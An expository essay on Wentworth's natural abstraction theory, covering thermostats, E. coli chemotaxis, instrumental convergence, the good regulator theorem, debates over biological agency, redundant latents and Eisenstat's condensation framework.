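The average of 1,000 consecutive readings gives the target to within about 0.05 degrees. If the dial has only whole-degree settings and nobody touches it, we can infer the setting almost with certainty from either a log from March or a log from June. Once we know the setting, one log barely helps us predict the other. The setting is then very nearly a natural latent between them.

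This works only if the disturbances average out. Suppose a steady draught cools the room by 0.5 degrees at every step. The temperature settles where the thermostat's correction balances the draught, which is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 degrees below the target. From the log alone, nobody could tell a target of 20 degrees with a draught from a target of 17.5 without one. Engineers often solve this with integral control, in which the thermostat adds up its past errors and keeps increasing the heat until the error averages zero. The room then settles at the target, and the running total becomes a record of how strong the draught is.

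Neither kind of thermostat protects its target from drift. If the dial slips at random by 0.01 degrees per step, it will typically be off by a degree after 10,000 steps, and the thermostat will hold the room at the wrong temperature just as firmly. A second controller could hold the dial in place, but it would need its own target. A series of controllers has to end with something that keeps its value in another way, such as a dial with notches or, in an organism, DNA that the cell copies and repairs.

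### How *E. coli* finds sugar

If someone drops a sugar cube into a tray of water containing *E. coli*, the bacteria soon gather around it. Wentworth treats this as a puzzle about agency in the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. A bacterium is so short that its measurements of the sugar gradient are extremely noisy, so it has to track the concentration over time.

The bacterium swims in a fairly straight line for about a second, then tumbles and sets off in a random new direction. If the concentration is rising, it puts off the next tumble. It therefore travels further on the runs that happen to lead towards the sugar. The chemistry works roughly as follows:

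1. Receptors on the surface bind sugar. This slows down an enzyme inside the cell that attaches phosphate groups to a messenger protein.
2. The messenger makes the cell tumble when it carries a phosphate group. More sugar therefore means fewer tumbles.
3. A slower reaction adds methyl groups to the receptors until the enzyme returns to its resting activity. If the sugar stays at a constant high level, the cell goes back to tumbling at its normal rate.

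The third step acts as a short memory that lets the cell respond to the change in sugar over the past few seconds. In the interview, Wentworth describes the memory as phosphate groups on the sensor, but biologists attribute it to the methyl groups. The reaction is a form of integral control. The enzyme's resting activity is the target, and the number of methyl groups records the background sugar level, much as the thermostat's running total records the draught.

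Wentworth is interested in how biologists talk about cells. They say that a cell gathers information, keeps a model of its surroundings and makes decisions. But the equations they write down describe chemical concentrations, with some feedback loops, and contain no goals or beliefs. He wants a method for finding the goals and beliefs in the equations, if they are really there. The same method might work on a neural network, which is also too large for anybody to understand number by number.

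Wentworth found a warning for this project in financial markets. It is very hard to make money reliably at a market's expense, and some well-known theorems seem to imply that anything nobody can exploit must behave as if it were maximising a single utility function. When Wentworth looked for the market's utility function, he found that economists had already proved there need not be one. He imagines traders who together hold 100 shares of Apple and 100 of Google, and who later hold 150 of each. They might then be willing to swap two shares of one for one of the other, or they might insist on one for one, depending on the trades along the way, because some paths leave more of the wealth with people who like Apple. The theorems had assumed that preferences don't depend on the path. "The market wants this" is therefore a partial abstraction, since it leaves out how wealth is distributed among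 the traders, which affects what the market will do next.

### Why agents with different goals want the same things

In 2020, Wentworth used abstraction to explain instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different final goals to seek the same intermediate goals, such as money or energy. Let X be some part of the world and Y the distant things an agent cares about.

1. Noise between X and Y wipes out everything about X except a summary f(X). In symbols, P(Y|X) = P(Y|f(X)).
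2. The agent's expected utility therefore depends on X only through f(X). If two states of X have the same summary, the agent has no reason to prefer one to the other.
3. This is true whatever the agent wants Y to be. Agents with different distant goals will all try to control f(X), and may have to compete for it.

Someone who wants the house colder next week could open a window for an hour or turn down the thermostat. The effect of opening the window is gone after about 20 steps, but the new thermostat setting keeps affecting the temperature. Two people who want different temperatures next week will therefore both adjust the thermostat.

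Wentworth applies the argument to time as well as distance. In a strategy game such as *StarCraft*, a player can move units anywhere on the map within a few minutes and can tear down buildings and rebuild them elsewhere. So the current positions of units and buildings hardly affect what the player can do much later, but the player's stock of resources does. He suspects that this lasting effect is part of what we mean by "resources".

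The argument is sound as far as it goes, but its conclusion is quite weak. It shows only that agents care about the same variable, f(X), not that they want it to have the same value. It also assumes that they all observe X through the same noise. A tenant who cares about the temperature and a landlord who cares about the gas bill need different facts about the boiler. Physics alone doesn't fix f(X) either, because agents who can measure and communicate can change which details survive. The exact voltage of one transistor normally makes no difference a few microns away, but if an engineer measures it and emails the result to a colleague in another country, it matters there.

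Wentworth's *Optimization at a Distance* (2022) applies this picture to agents in general, treating them as things that steer parts of the world far from themselves. Only a summary of what such an agent does reaches its target. One reader liked the idea of redefining an agent's actions as their distant effects, but worried that this assumes the agent already has the right concepts.

Wentworth then proved a limit on such steering. He measures optimisation in bits, as the KL divergence between the outcomes with the optimiser and the outcomes without it. If a marble could be in any of 16 slots of a box, and somebody tips the box so that it must be in one of 4, that is log₂(16/4) = 2 bits of optimisation. Let P be the probabilities with the optimiser, Q those without it, M its direct output and Y the distant target. Suppose the world turns M into Y in the same way in both cases. Then

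D<sub>KL</sub>(P[Y]‖Q[Y]) ≤ D<sub>KL</sub>(P[M]‖Q[M])

To prove this, we can write the divergence for M and Y together in two ways. It equals the divergence for M, because the step from M to Y is the same in both cases. It also equals the divergence for Y plus whatever M adds once we know Y, which can't be negative. The divergence for Y therefore can't exceed the divergence for M, so optimisation, like information in the Telephone theorem, can't increase with distance.

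Feedback makes bits of optimisation harder to count. Suppose a window is open half the time, at random, and the room is comfortable only if the heater is on when the window is open and off when it is shut. A heater that switches on and off at random keeps the room comfortable half the time, while one that responds to the window keeps it comfortable all the time, which is 1 bit of optimisation. Both heaters are on half the time, so we would count 0 bits if we looked only at the heater. The theorem doesn't apply here unless M includes the window, because the heater's effect on comfort depends on the window. The missing bit is the mutual information between the heater and the window. A good controller's output can therefore look entirely random to anyone who doesn't know what it is responding to.

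### Modular organisms in a modular world

Organisms have parts that work fairly independently of one another. Biologists can fuse pieces of two proteins and find that each piece still does its job. They can make a bacterium follow a different chemical by swapping its receptor, and make a fly grow legs in place of antennae by altering a few genes.

One leading explanation is that organisms face demands that vary separately. A new habitat may have different food but the same air, so an animal whose gut and lungs are largely independent can change its gut without spoiling its lungs. In simple simulations of evolution that tested this idea, modular designs appeared when the tasks varied in a modular way. Wentworth adds that when demands vary separately, distant parts of the environment are independent given their summaries, which is how he defines a world that abstracts well. He therefore expected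 a theorem showing that evolution in such a world tends to produce organisms whose internal structure matches the structure of their environment.

Nobody has proved such a theorem about modularity. A reader suggested a simpler explanation for modularity, that modular designs are easier for evolution to alter and would do well in almost any environment. By the time of the AXRP interview, Wentworth thought that researchers didn't yet have the right language for the question. They usually measure modularity by drawing a network of connections and checking whether it falls into clusters. He wanted to measure how much information flows between the parts instead, and expected theorems about the cruder network measure to need strong assumptions and prove little.

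The word "optimisation" can also blur the argument. *Selection vs Control* proposes splitting it into two ideas. Evolution is a case of selection, since it produces many variants and keeps those that do well. A thermostat is a case of control, because it has only one room and must act on it as things happen. *E. coli* involves both, since selection built its control circuit. Wentworth's hoped-for theorem is about selection, so it wouldn't imply that every good controller has an internal structure resembling the world.

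### The good regulator theorem

Many people think a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby shows this. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* describes a regulator that sees the state S of a system and chooses a response R. S and R together determine an outcome. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, meaning that it minimizes the outcome's entropy.

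A good regulator never responds to the same state in ways that lead to different outcomes, because it could lower the entropy of the outcomes by always choosing the response that leads to the likelier outcome overall. If two responses to a state lead to the same outcome, the regulator can drop one without changing the result. The simplest good regulator therefore always gives the same response to the same state, which means R is a function of S.

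That is all "model" means in the theorem. The thermostat's correction, k(r − x), is a function of the temperature, though the thermostat contains no representation of the walls, the weather or the window. A regulator that responds the same way to every state also counts as a model, if that response is best. And since the regulator has access to the whole state, it never has to infer anything from incomplete evidence, which is the main reason to want a model. In 2020 Wentworth cited the theorem as showing that a maximally successful and simple regulator must be isomorphic to its system, meaning that the two have exactly the same structure, but the theorem proves much less than this.

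He later proposed a stronger version, the "Gooder Regulator" theorem, in which the regulator receives some data, stores a message, and only afterwards is given one of many possible games to play. The smallest message that lets it do as well as possible in every game must distinguish any two sets of data that lead to different beliefs about the system.

Suppose Carol watches 1,000 flips of her coin and will later have to bet on its bias, but doesn't yet know which bets she will be offered. She needs to remember the number of heads, which takes just under 10 bits, but can forget their order. If she knew that the only bet would be an even-money one on the next flip, she would need just one bit to record whether heads or tails came up more often. A regulator needs a detailed model only if it has to be ready for many different tasks, and the thermostat has just one task.

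*Natural Abstraction*, a mathematical essay distinct from the similarly titled 2023 review of Wentworth's work, also corrects his claim that the message in this theorem contains all the information in the regulator's beliefs. Suppose another observer's coin comes from a factory whose coins are nearly all fair. That observer must also remember the number of heads, but after 600 heads in 1,000 flips will believe something different from Carol about the coin. The message is the same, so the difference must lie in how each of them uses it. In general, only the regulator as a whole has to reflect the right beliefs.

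### When different agents keep the same information

The same essay examines when agents with different utilities would choose to remember the same things. Each agent observes the state of the world, stores one of a limited number of signals, and then acts on the signal alone. Agents remember the same things if they sort the states into signals in the same way.

With no further assumptions, they almost never would. Blackwell's theorem, a result in decision theory, shows that one way of sorting is at least as good as another for every possible agent only if we could produce the second by scrambling or merging the signals of the first. Suppose two agents each have four signals, and one records the season while the other records the direction of the wind. Neither scheme is better for everyone, because each leaves out information that some agent could use.

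The agents agree more if their utilities depend on the world only through some system S. They can then all ignore differences in the data that don't affect their beliefs about S. They can all use the same scheme if they have enough signals to record everything relevant, but with any fewer they again disagree about what to leave out.

This affects Wentworth's argument about distant goals. If noise reduces X to a small summary f(X) and every agent has room to store it, they can all use the same concept. But if f(X) is too large for them to store, we can't predict which parts they will keep just from knowing that they all depend on it.

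Agents can agree even with few signals if they also share the same means of getting what they want. The essay's example amounts to a machine that gives out any prize on request if the user also enters either the colour of the day, one of four, or the number of the day, one of five. Entering the number always works, but entering the colour fails 1 percent of the time. An agent that can store only four signals should still remember the colour, because four signals can distinguish only four of the five numbers. An agent with five signals should remember the number. Agents with the same number of signals agree on what to remember, whatever prize they want.

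But knowing the colour gives no information about the number. An agent with slightly more memory therefore uses a completely different concept, not a more detailed version of the old one. The machine is contrived, and more realistic environments may rule such cases out. It still shows that convergence among agents of the same capacity doesn't guarantee convergence between agents of different capacities, which the hypothesis would need in order to apply to humans and much more capable AI systems.

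*Natural Abstraction* proves only a weak general result, that some ways of sorting the world are more useful than others to most agents because they leave more outcomes within reach. On this view, a preference for natural abstractions is a form of instrumental convergence in which information is the resource. The model leaves out distance, separate parts of the world and the resources that computation requires, and it assumes that every agent uses its signals perfectly.

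### From lasting to acting

A thermostat controls a room's temperature but can't repair itself, and a rock lasts for millions of years without controlling anything. A system might both control something and last a long time without being an agent.

Marletto's argument for a recipe also applies to any machine that outlasts its own parts. Such a machine also needs a supply of energy and materials, somewhere to put waste, and a way to shield, mend or replace its repair equipment. These requirements closely resemble the standard instrumental goals of preserving one's goals, acquiring resources and staying in existence. They arise because things wear out, and a bacterium meets all of them without reasoning about what it needs. The argument does not imply that the system will foresee threats, make plans or resist being switched off. An AI model that relies on people to supply its electricity and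 replace its chips also persists as part of a larger arrangement that meets these requirements, with people doing most of the maintenance.

Not every organised system needs a recipe to persist. Thomas (2026), in *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution*, points to tumours, communities of microbes and networks of molecules from before the origin of life. These can persist in an organised way without clearly reproducing or inheriting anything as wholes. Of the three, only the early molecular networks were not made of cells with DNA.

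Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, use self-maintenance only as a first test of whether something has goals. They imagine taking it out of its normal surroundings and putting it back at a random place within them. A free-living cell or a whole hive of honey bees will usually carry on. A kidney will die unless a surgeon reconnects it in exactly the right way, and a single human gene won't get copied. Anything that passes is only a candidate for having goals, and Bourrat and Barron leave open whether a bacterium represents its surroundings at all.

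*Agency as Internal Control*, by Babcock and McShea, defines agency without reference to survival. In their account, one thing controls another if changes in the first reliably show up in the second. This is broader than the engineering sense of control because it needs no target. A system is an agent to the extent that larger structures inside it control smaller ones. A rock falling down a well has almost no agency, a bacterium has some, and a beetle with many layers of nerve circuits has more. Hurricanes have a little, because their rotation shapes the eye and the wall of cloud around it.

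Oddly, this definition gives a bacterium in a sugar gradient less agency than one with no gradient to follow, because the sugar partly directs where it goes. Similarly, dung beetles steer by polarised light from the sky and get lost if an experimenter fits them with a small cap that blocks their view. By this definition, the lost beetle has gained agency. Babcock and McShea accept this, and argue that organisms do well by giving up some of their agency to the environment. The definition is consistent, but it measures something very different from the ability to find sugar, which is what interested Wentworth about *E. coli*. It also requires counting the levels inside a system, which assumes that we already know how to divide the system up.

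### Whether agency explains anything

James DiFrisco and his co-author Gawne think biologists should drop the idea of agency. In *Biological agency* (*Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, 2025), they argue that feedback mechanisms that evolved by natural selection explain the same facts better. They mainly criticise writers who say that neither mechanisms nor selection can explain agency. DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that agency is a psychological concept, traditionally used for human behaviour. In *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024) take nearly the opposite view, that there is no life without agency.

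One of DiFrisco and Gawne's examples is again *E. coli*, which switches to digesting lactose when lactose is present and its preferred sugar, glucose, is scarce. We could say that the cell decides to change its diet, or that its network of genes has two stable states and two proteins that respond to the sugars move it from one to the other. Biologists can use the second description to calculate when the switch will happen. DiFrisco and Gawne also note that some purely chemical reactions have several stable states, and nobody thinks those reactions make choices.

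Their most important objection is that behaviour alone doesn't determine a goal. Animals reliably end up dead, from many different starting points and despite many disturbances, but death isn't their goal. A goal can explain behaviour only if it corresponds to something we can detect independently of that behaviour. Otherwise "the wound healed because the body was trying to heal it" only repeats that the wound healed. They say that when an animal's behaviour looks purposeful, the purpose comes from past selection. For example, some insects lay their eggs on car bonnets, apparently mistaking the shine for water. The behaviour is useless there, but it makes sense as a response that led their ancestors to ponds.

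The science writer Philip Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, calls this a category error. He sees agency as something for biologists to explain, and says it does not compete with natural selection as an explanation. Evolution also produced eyes, but nobody would try to explain how eyes work without optics. Foxes did evolve to chase hares, but that doesn't tell us whether a particular fox will chase a particular hare, or when the hare will turn. He compares agency to melting, which is real even though it consists entirely of molecules moving. He does agree with DiFrisco and Gawne that some supporters of agency have made it sound more mysterious than it is.

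The two sides are closer than they sound, since both accept that feedback produces the behavior and that the feedback evolved. They disagree about whether "agent" picks out a common pattern worth having a word for, which is much the same question as whether it is a natural abstraction.

The thermostat's target meets DiFrisco and Gawne's demand. We can turn the dial and watch the room settle at a new temperature, so the target is more than a description of where the room ended up. *E. coli* has no dial, but biologists can alter the enzymes that add and remove methyl groups and see how the cell's resting activity changes. These tests identify a target in the control-theory sense, but they don't show that the bacterium wants anything.

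In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* swims towards some chemicals it can't use as food if they bind to the same receptors as chemicals it can. Someone who thinks the cell is looking for food will predict its path correctly in almost any pond but wrongly in Adler's experiment, while someone who knows what the receptors respond to will be right in both. Bourrat and Barron similarly conclude that goal-based explanations in general are shorter and need less calculation than a full account of the mechanism, and can suggest what to look for, but may leave out a detail that turns out to matter.

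## Dogs and pencils: summaries that capture part of what is shared

Nobody could tell from a single atom that it came from a dog. A carbon atom in a dog is identical to one in a cat or a pencil, and could have the same position and speed in any of them. But somebody who knew the types and positions of a random 2 percent of the dog's atoms would see the outline of a dog, and so would somebody who knew a different 2 percent.

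This fits awkwardly with the theory of natural latents, which requires each observable to reveal the latent by itself. "Dog" fails this redundancy condition completely if the observables are single atoms, but passes easily if they are the front and back halves of the animal. For many everyday concepts, we seem to need some of the parts to recover the information, but nowhere near all of them.

### Abstractions as redundant information

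*Abstractions as Redundant Information* (Wentworth, 2022) proposes that a good abstraction is information that we can learn in many places and apply in many places. For example, somebody who doesn't know that pencils usually have a graphite core could learn it from almost any pencil, and could then predict what is inside almost any other. Similarly, we can learn how fast a gear is turning from any small patch of its metal, then predict the motion of every other patch.

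To make this precise, he uses resampling, which Soares later criticised. It involves repeatedly discarding the value of one variable and redrawing it from its probabilities given all the others. Suppose the variables are the genomes of many people. A redrawn genome will match the others wherever they all agree. Where 10 percent of the others carry a mutation, the new genome has about a 10 percent chance of getting it. After many rounds, nobody can tell which people had the mutation at the start, but the sequence common to everyone is still there.

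Only information that the variables share exactly can survive endless redrawing. Suppose one variable is a coin toss and the other is a written record of it. If the record is always right, either one can be redrawn from the other without error. If the record is wrong 10 percent of the time, every redraw can introduce an error, and the original result is gradually lost, like the noisy bit in the game of Telephone.

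Many inexact variables can together preserve information for a long time, as the average length of the copied strings did. Wentworth's example is a large number of independent measurements of one stick. If 10,000 measurements are each typically off by 1 millimetre, their average drifts by only about 0.14 millimetres in 100 rounds, but by about 14 millimetres in a million. In practice, Wentworth is interested in information that lasts a long time in this sense.

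Wentworth's main result connects resampling to the Telephone theorem. Information that travels through many layers of a gear must be present in every layer. If we forget one layer, the others still hold that information, so resampling preserves it. Distant parts of the gear are therefore independent once we know everything that resampling preserves. This one summary works for every direction a message might travel, whereas the Telephone theorem allowed a different summary for each. He aimed only for a physicist's level of rigour and expected the proofs to contain subtle errors in their use of infinite limits.

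### How many parts should be enough

Wentworth and Lorell distinguish two kinds of redundancy. Under strong redundancy, each observable alone is enough to work out the latent. Under weak redundancy, we can still work out the latent after dropping any one observable. With two observables these conditions are the same, because dropping one leaves only the other. With all the atoms in a dog they are very different, because strong redundancy requires us to work out the latent from any single atom, while weak redundancy lets us use all the atoms but one.

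Strong redundancy is too strict, because no single atom is enough to identify the dog, while weak redundancy is too permissive. If two neighbouring atoms always vibrate together, we could drop either and still learn about the vibration from the other. A weakly redundant latent can therefore include the vibrations of every such pair, which have nothing to do with dogs. Wentworth's own objection is that he could still recognise the dog with far more than one atom missing.

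He would like a condition in between, such as requiring that most random samples of 2 percent of the atoms be enough. He hoped to prove that under such a condition, the atoms' joint distribution has a simple form once we know the latent, with a smaller error when smaller samples are enough. The obvious version fails because a group can contain information that none of its members contains.

The simplest case uses the XOR operation, which compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin and writes the result on a slip of paper. They then write the opposite result on a second slip if an animal is a dog, or the same result if it is a cat. Each slip alone is equally likely to show heads or tails, but the two differ exactly when the animal is a dog.

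The same trick can hide a bit among 1,000 parts so that any 20 of them reveal it and any 19 reveal nothing. For each possible group of 20, we give 19 members a random bit and the last member whatever bit makes the XOR of all 20 equal the secret. Each part belongs to about 7 × 10<sup>39</sup> groups, so it must hold that many bits. Wentworth thought that a reasonable limit on the size of each part might therefore rule out such cases. But Shamir's secret sharing, a method from cryptography, needs only about 10 bits per part. A limit on size is therefore probably not enough, and the theorem would need another way to exclude objects that work like codes.

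Some real objects might come close to this. One reader described a tiny machine, built atom by atom, whose arm could be in the same position whether the machine was travelling or gathering materials. No small piece would be enough to tell what the whole machine was doing. The reader suggested comparing the machine at different times, since each frame of a film of it might reveal its state. But the reader found this an unsatisfying way to explain what the parts have in common at one moment.

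For the general concept "dog", as opposed to one particular dog, Wentworth and Lorell use one random group of perhaps 10,000 dogs as the first observable and another such group as the second. They use large groups because a single dog might have three legs, which makes it a poor guide to dogs in general. If 1 percent of all dogs have three legs, the share in each group will usually be between 0.8 and 1.2 percent. This works less well for quantities that depend on rare extremes. Two random groups of 10,000 people have almost the same average height, but a single billionaire in one group can make their average wealth very different.

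The resulting latent contains far more than anyone knows about dogs. For example, it includes the typical dog genome, which has billions of letters. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that people can use a natural latent without knowing its value. People assume that dogs share many general properties, most of which people haven't learned, and treat each dog's other features as specific to that dog.

Choosing groups of dogs looks circular, since somebody who collects 10,000 dogs must already know what a dog is. Wentworth replies by comparing this to a clustering algorithm, which assigns each animal to the group whose average it most resembles, recalculates the averages and repeats. Although the groups and averages are defined in terms of each other, usually only a few answers satisfy both definitions. Someone still has to choose which properties to compare, but Wentworth expects genomes, fur and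 barks to all give much the same groups. The reader who raised the problem agreed that this stability was important, but thought it only moved the question from the choice of objects to the choice of properties.

### Two vets and a dog

A summary can miss information even when every quantity is known exactly. For example, two vets each fill in a card about the same dog. The first question is whether the dog is male, and they always agree. The second is whether it is over five years old, which they judge from its teeth, and they agree 90 percent of the time. Across all dogs, each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, and sex is independent of age.

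The answers about sex on the two cards, X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>, share exactly 1 bit. The answers about age share 1 − H(0.1) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits, where H(0.1) is the entropy of an event with a 10 percent probability. The cards therefore have 1.531 bits of mutual information.

The dog's sex is perfectly redundant, because either card reveals it, but it doesn't mediate between the cards. Somebody who knows the dog is male and sees "over five" on one card will still expect "over five" on the other. The sex accounts for 1 bit and leaves a mediation error of 0.531 bits, so it is a partial abstraction that captures about 65 percent of what the cards share.

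Information theorists have two other ways to measure what the cards have in common, and both give different answers:

- Gács–Körner common information, which Péter Gács and János Körner introduced in 1973, is the entropy of the largest variable that we can compute exactly from each card alone. For these cards it is 1 bit. The answers about age add nothing, because all four combinations of yes and no occur, so no informative function of one vet's answer always matches a function of the other's.
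- Wyner common information, which Aaron Wyner introduced in 1975, is the smallest amount of information about the cards that a mediator can contain. In symbols, it is the minimum of I(W;X<sub>1</sub>,X<sub>2</sub>) over all latents W that make X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> independent.

If each vet independently misjudges the dog's true age group about 5.3 percent of the time, they agree with probability 0.947² + 0.053², or 90 percent. The true age group then mediates between their two answers about age, and it contains 1 + H(0.1) − 2H(0.053) = 0.873 bits of information about them, the least any mediator can contain. Adding the bit for sex gives a Wyner figure of about 1.873 bits.

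The Gács–Körner figure is never more than the mutual information, and the Wyner figure is never less. This is because a variable that we can compute from either card alone can't contain more bits than the cards share, and a mediator has to contain at least as many. An exact natural latent, if one exists, is both kinds of variable, so its entropy is no more than the Gács–Körner figure and no less than the Wyner figure. All three measures must then be equal. Conversely, if the Gács–Körner figure equals the mutual information, the variable common to both cards accounts for all the information they share and is a natural latent.

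For the vets' cards the figures are 1, 1.531 and 1.873, so there is no exact natural latent, and every candidate has some error:

| Latent | Mediation error (bits) | Doubt left by first card (bits) | Doubt left by second card (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.531 | 0 | 0 |
| Sex | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |
| Sex and the first vet's answer about age | 0 | 0 | 0.469 |
| Sex and true age group | 0 | 0.298 | 0.298 |

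The Gács–Körner measure ignores agreement that is only nearly perfect. If the vets agreed about age 99.9 percent of the time, the mutual information would be 1.989 bits and the Wyner figure 1.999, but the Gács–Körner figure would still be 1. It would jump to 2 only if they always agreed. Resampling has the same limitation. If we keep redrawing one card from the other, the dog's sex is always preserved, but all information about its age is eventually lost.

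Using larger observables solves much of the problem. Suppose ten vets judge the dog's age, making independent mistakes, and we divide them into two panels of five. Each panel's judgments leave about 0.008 bits of uncertainty about the true age group, compared with 0.298 bits for a single vet's judgment. The true age group still mediates perfectly between the panels, so together with the dog's sex it is very nearly a natural latent. Similarly, "dog" is a poor latent over single atoms but a good one over large samples of them.

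### The largest redundant latent

When no natural latent exists, an observer could still look for the largest redundant latent. In May 2025 Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 for a proof that any two observables have one. The latent had to be approximately redundant, contain approximately all the information in every other redundant latent, and be approximately a function of the observables. They wanted each error to be a small multiple of the error allowed in the other latents.

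The proof is easy if no errors are allowed. The vets' cards fall into two separate blocks, one for male dogs and one for female, as the playing cards in the two envelopes did. If two cards can occur together, a redundant latent must have the same probabilities given either one, so its probabilities are the same for every card in a block. The block's label therefore contains all the information that any redundant latent can have about the cards. The label's entropy is the Gács–Körner common information.

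The approximate version is false if the errors must stay within a fixed multiple, as a reader later argued with a counterexample. Suppose Alice sends Bob a file of a million random binary digits, but one time in a thousand the transmission fails and he gets a blank page. The first digit is almost perfectly redundant, because Alice's file always reveals it and Bob's copy leaves an average of only 0.001 bits of uncertainty about it. The same is true of every other digit, so a largest redundant latent would have to determine each one almost perfectly.

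One candidate for the latent is the whole file, but Bob is missing all million digits when his page is blank, so his average uncertainty about it is 1,000 bits. Another candidate is whatever Bob received. This reveals whether the transmission failed, which Alice's file doesn't, so her uncertainty about it is about 0.011 bits, or 11 times the error for a single digit. With a failure rate of one in a million it would be 21 times, and the ratio grows without limit as failures become rarer. No compromise avoids the problem, because a latent that hardly reveals whether the transmission failed must often contain the digits even when it did fail, and then Bob can't recover them.

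The counterexample doesn't rule out a weaker result in which the permitted multiple grows slowly as the errors shrink. It also doesn't affect the theorem Lorell proved in August 2026, which assumes that a good stochastic natural latent exists.

### Information that only some things share

Even exact information is often shared by only some of the observables. Firs have cones and needles in common, but acacias don't share them. What we can learn from any tree therefore leaves these features out, so conditioning on it doesn't make the firs independent of one another. Conditioning on the concept "fir" would, but nobody could infer that concept from an acacia. The collection of all trees thus has no natural latent.

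One proposal is to work in levels. We first find a latent for firs, another for acacias and so on, then treat these latents as the observables and look for a latent over them. That higher latent is "tree", or whatever all the types have in common. The same approach might help with the dog's atoms if we could find molecules as latents over atoms, then larger structures as latents over molecules, and continue up to the whole animal.

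A more general proposal is to label each latent with the groups of observables that are enough to recover it. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each see different but overlapping parts of a town. A fact is strongly redundant if any one of them can work it out alone, and weakly redundant if any two can work it out together. Some facts are mixed cases that Alice can work out alone but Bob and Carol can only work out together. These labels form a lattice, an ordering in which some conditions are stricter than others and some can't be compared. Partial information decomposition uses the same lattice. The lattice could show which concepts everybody has and which only some people could share.

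The lattice grows quickly, from 18 labels for three observables to 7,579 for five. It also doesn't determine which latents are worth having. No mind could keep a concept for every possible group of dogs, because just twenty dogs can form more than a million groups, each with its own common properties, such as grey fur and three legs.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, organises the information common to every group of observables at once. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains it by analogy with an information desk. Clerks answer questions using notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a guest asks one or more questions, the clerk fetches every notebook with a relevant tag. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible.

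Suppose fluid mechanics and population dynamics both require differential equations. If each subject's notebook explains them, the clerk must fetch the explanation twice for a guest who asks about both subjects. If the explanation is in a notebook tagged with every subject, the clerk must fetch it even for a guest who asks about birds. The best place is a notebook tagged with only the two subjects that need it. *Condensation and Relevance* (2026) says that ordinary compression mashes all the information together, whereas condensation sorts it so that a typical question needs only a few pieces.

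In the mathematical version, the answers are variables X<sub>1</sub>, …, X<sub>n</sub>, and the notebooks are latents. For each group A of variables there can be a latent Y<sub>A</sub>. We must be able to calculate each X<sub>i</sub> exactly from the latents whose groups include it. The cost of a question about a group B is

cost(B) = Σ H(Y<sub>A</sub> | all Y<sub>C</sub> where C contains A and more)

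The sum covers every group A that overlaps B. The entropies are conditional because a clerk who fetches a specialised notebook always fetches the more general ones above it, so the specialised one doesn't have to repeat their contents. The sum can't be less than H(X<sub>B</sub>), the entropy of the answers. A condensation is perfect if it reaches this minimum for every group B.

*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example in which a coin toss chooses a topic, animals or tools. Three words follow, each "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, or "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. The best arrangement has one latent for the topic, tagged with all three words, and one private latent for each word's remaining choice. Answering a question about two words then takes 3 bits. Storing each word separately takes 4 bits, because both words contain the topic. Tagging the topic with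 only the second and third words also takes 4 bits for a question about the first two.

Eisenstat's main theorem is that two people who condense the same variables perfectly must have corresponding concepts. For any group A of the variables, the collection of one person's latents tagged with A or with a larger group containing A determines the other person's collection, and vice versa. The theorem compares collections because a specialised latent may only make sense together with the general ones above it. Eisenstat proves a similar result with error terms for nearly perfect condensations, although information may leak into neighbouring latents.

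In a perfect condensation, each latent must be recoverable from any single variable it is tagged with. Given the more general latents above it, each latent must also be independent of everything except the latents below it. These conditions closely resemble redundancy and mediation, and a natural latent is essentially a condensation with one shared latent and a private remainder for each observable. Condensation allows many shared latents, so it can include both "tree" and "fir". Together, all the latents that belong to at least two observables form a latent that satisfies mediation and weak redundancy.

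Condensation doesn't solve the problem of the two vets, whose cards share some information only approximately. It shows who pays for the error instead. The table gives the extra cost, in bits, of three ways to arrange the information:

| Shared latent | Question about first card | Question about second card | Question about both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0 | 0 | 0.531 |
| Sex and true age group | 0.298 | 0.298 | 0.127 |
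| The whole first card | 0 | 0.469 | 0 |

XOR is a problem here too. Suppose two bits are independent coin tosses and a third is 1 when they differ. Any two of the bits are independent, so there is nothing to put in a shared latent. However, any two determine the third, so all three together contain only 2 bits of information, but answering a question about all three takes 3 bits if we store them separately. Demski notes that, for this kind of reason, some data have no good condensation even approximately.

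He also thinks condensation is a poor model of how minds work. It ignores the effort of calculating an answer, and it depends on guests asking several questions at once. If we counted "What are the capitals of France and Germany?" as a single question, the clerk could keep one notebook for each possible question and never need to share anything.

*Research Directions in Condensation* (2026) describes a newer version, *almost perfect* condensation, which relaxes the requirement that every single variable reveal the latent. A latent only needs to be recoverable from a large enough selection of the variables it is tagged with. The paper's example is a set of dice with unknown biases, where each observation is the sum of two rolls. One sum reveals little about any die, but many sums that include the same die reveal its bias. This is close to the condition Wentworth wanted for dogs. If the latents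 are also well separated, meaning that their groups differ enough, two people's latents should match one to one.

Real scenes often lack this separation. The position of a tree and the shape of one of its larger branches involve many of the same points in a picture, so it is hard to require enough points to reveal the tree without also requiring some from the branch. Counting variables is also a problem, because many points close together reveal less about a shape than the same number spread out. Two people might summarise a random walk by listing its positions at different sets of steps. Each position on one list can be estimated from a few on the other, but the lists don't match item by item. This agreement is weaker than the hypothesis needs if natural abstractions are supposed to be discrete.

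There is little experimental evidence so far. Kirchner used the condensation cost to compare two ways of extracting features from small language models: sparse autoencoders, which find many features that are each active only occasionally, and principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the model's activity varies most. On artificial data with seven hidden yes-or-no facts, the autoencoder got 86 percent of the way to the best possible score and easily beat principal component analysis. It also did better on the opening words of children's stories. But it did worse on a task where the hidden fact was which of 50 words had come first. With only four features, it used each for a single word, while principal component analysis divided the whole list into broad groups. Kirchner didn't test whether two good condensations find the same concepts, which is the claim that matters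 most for natural abstractions.

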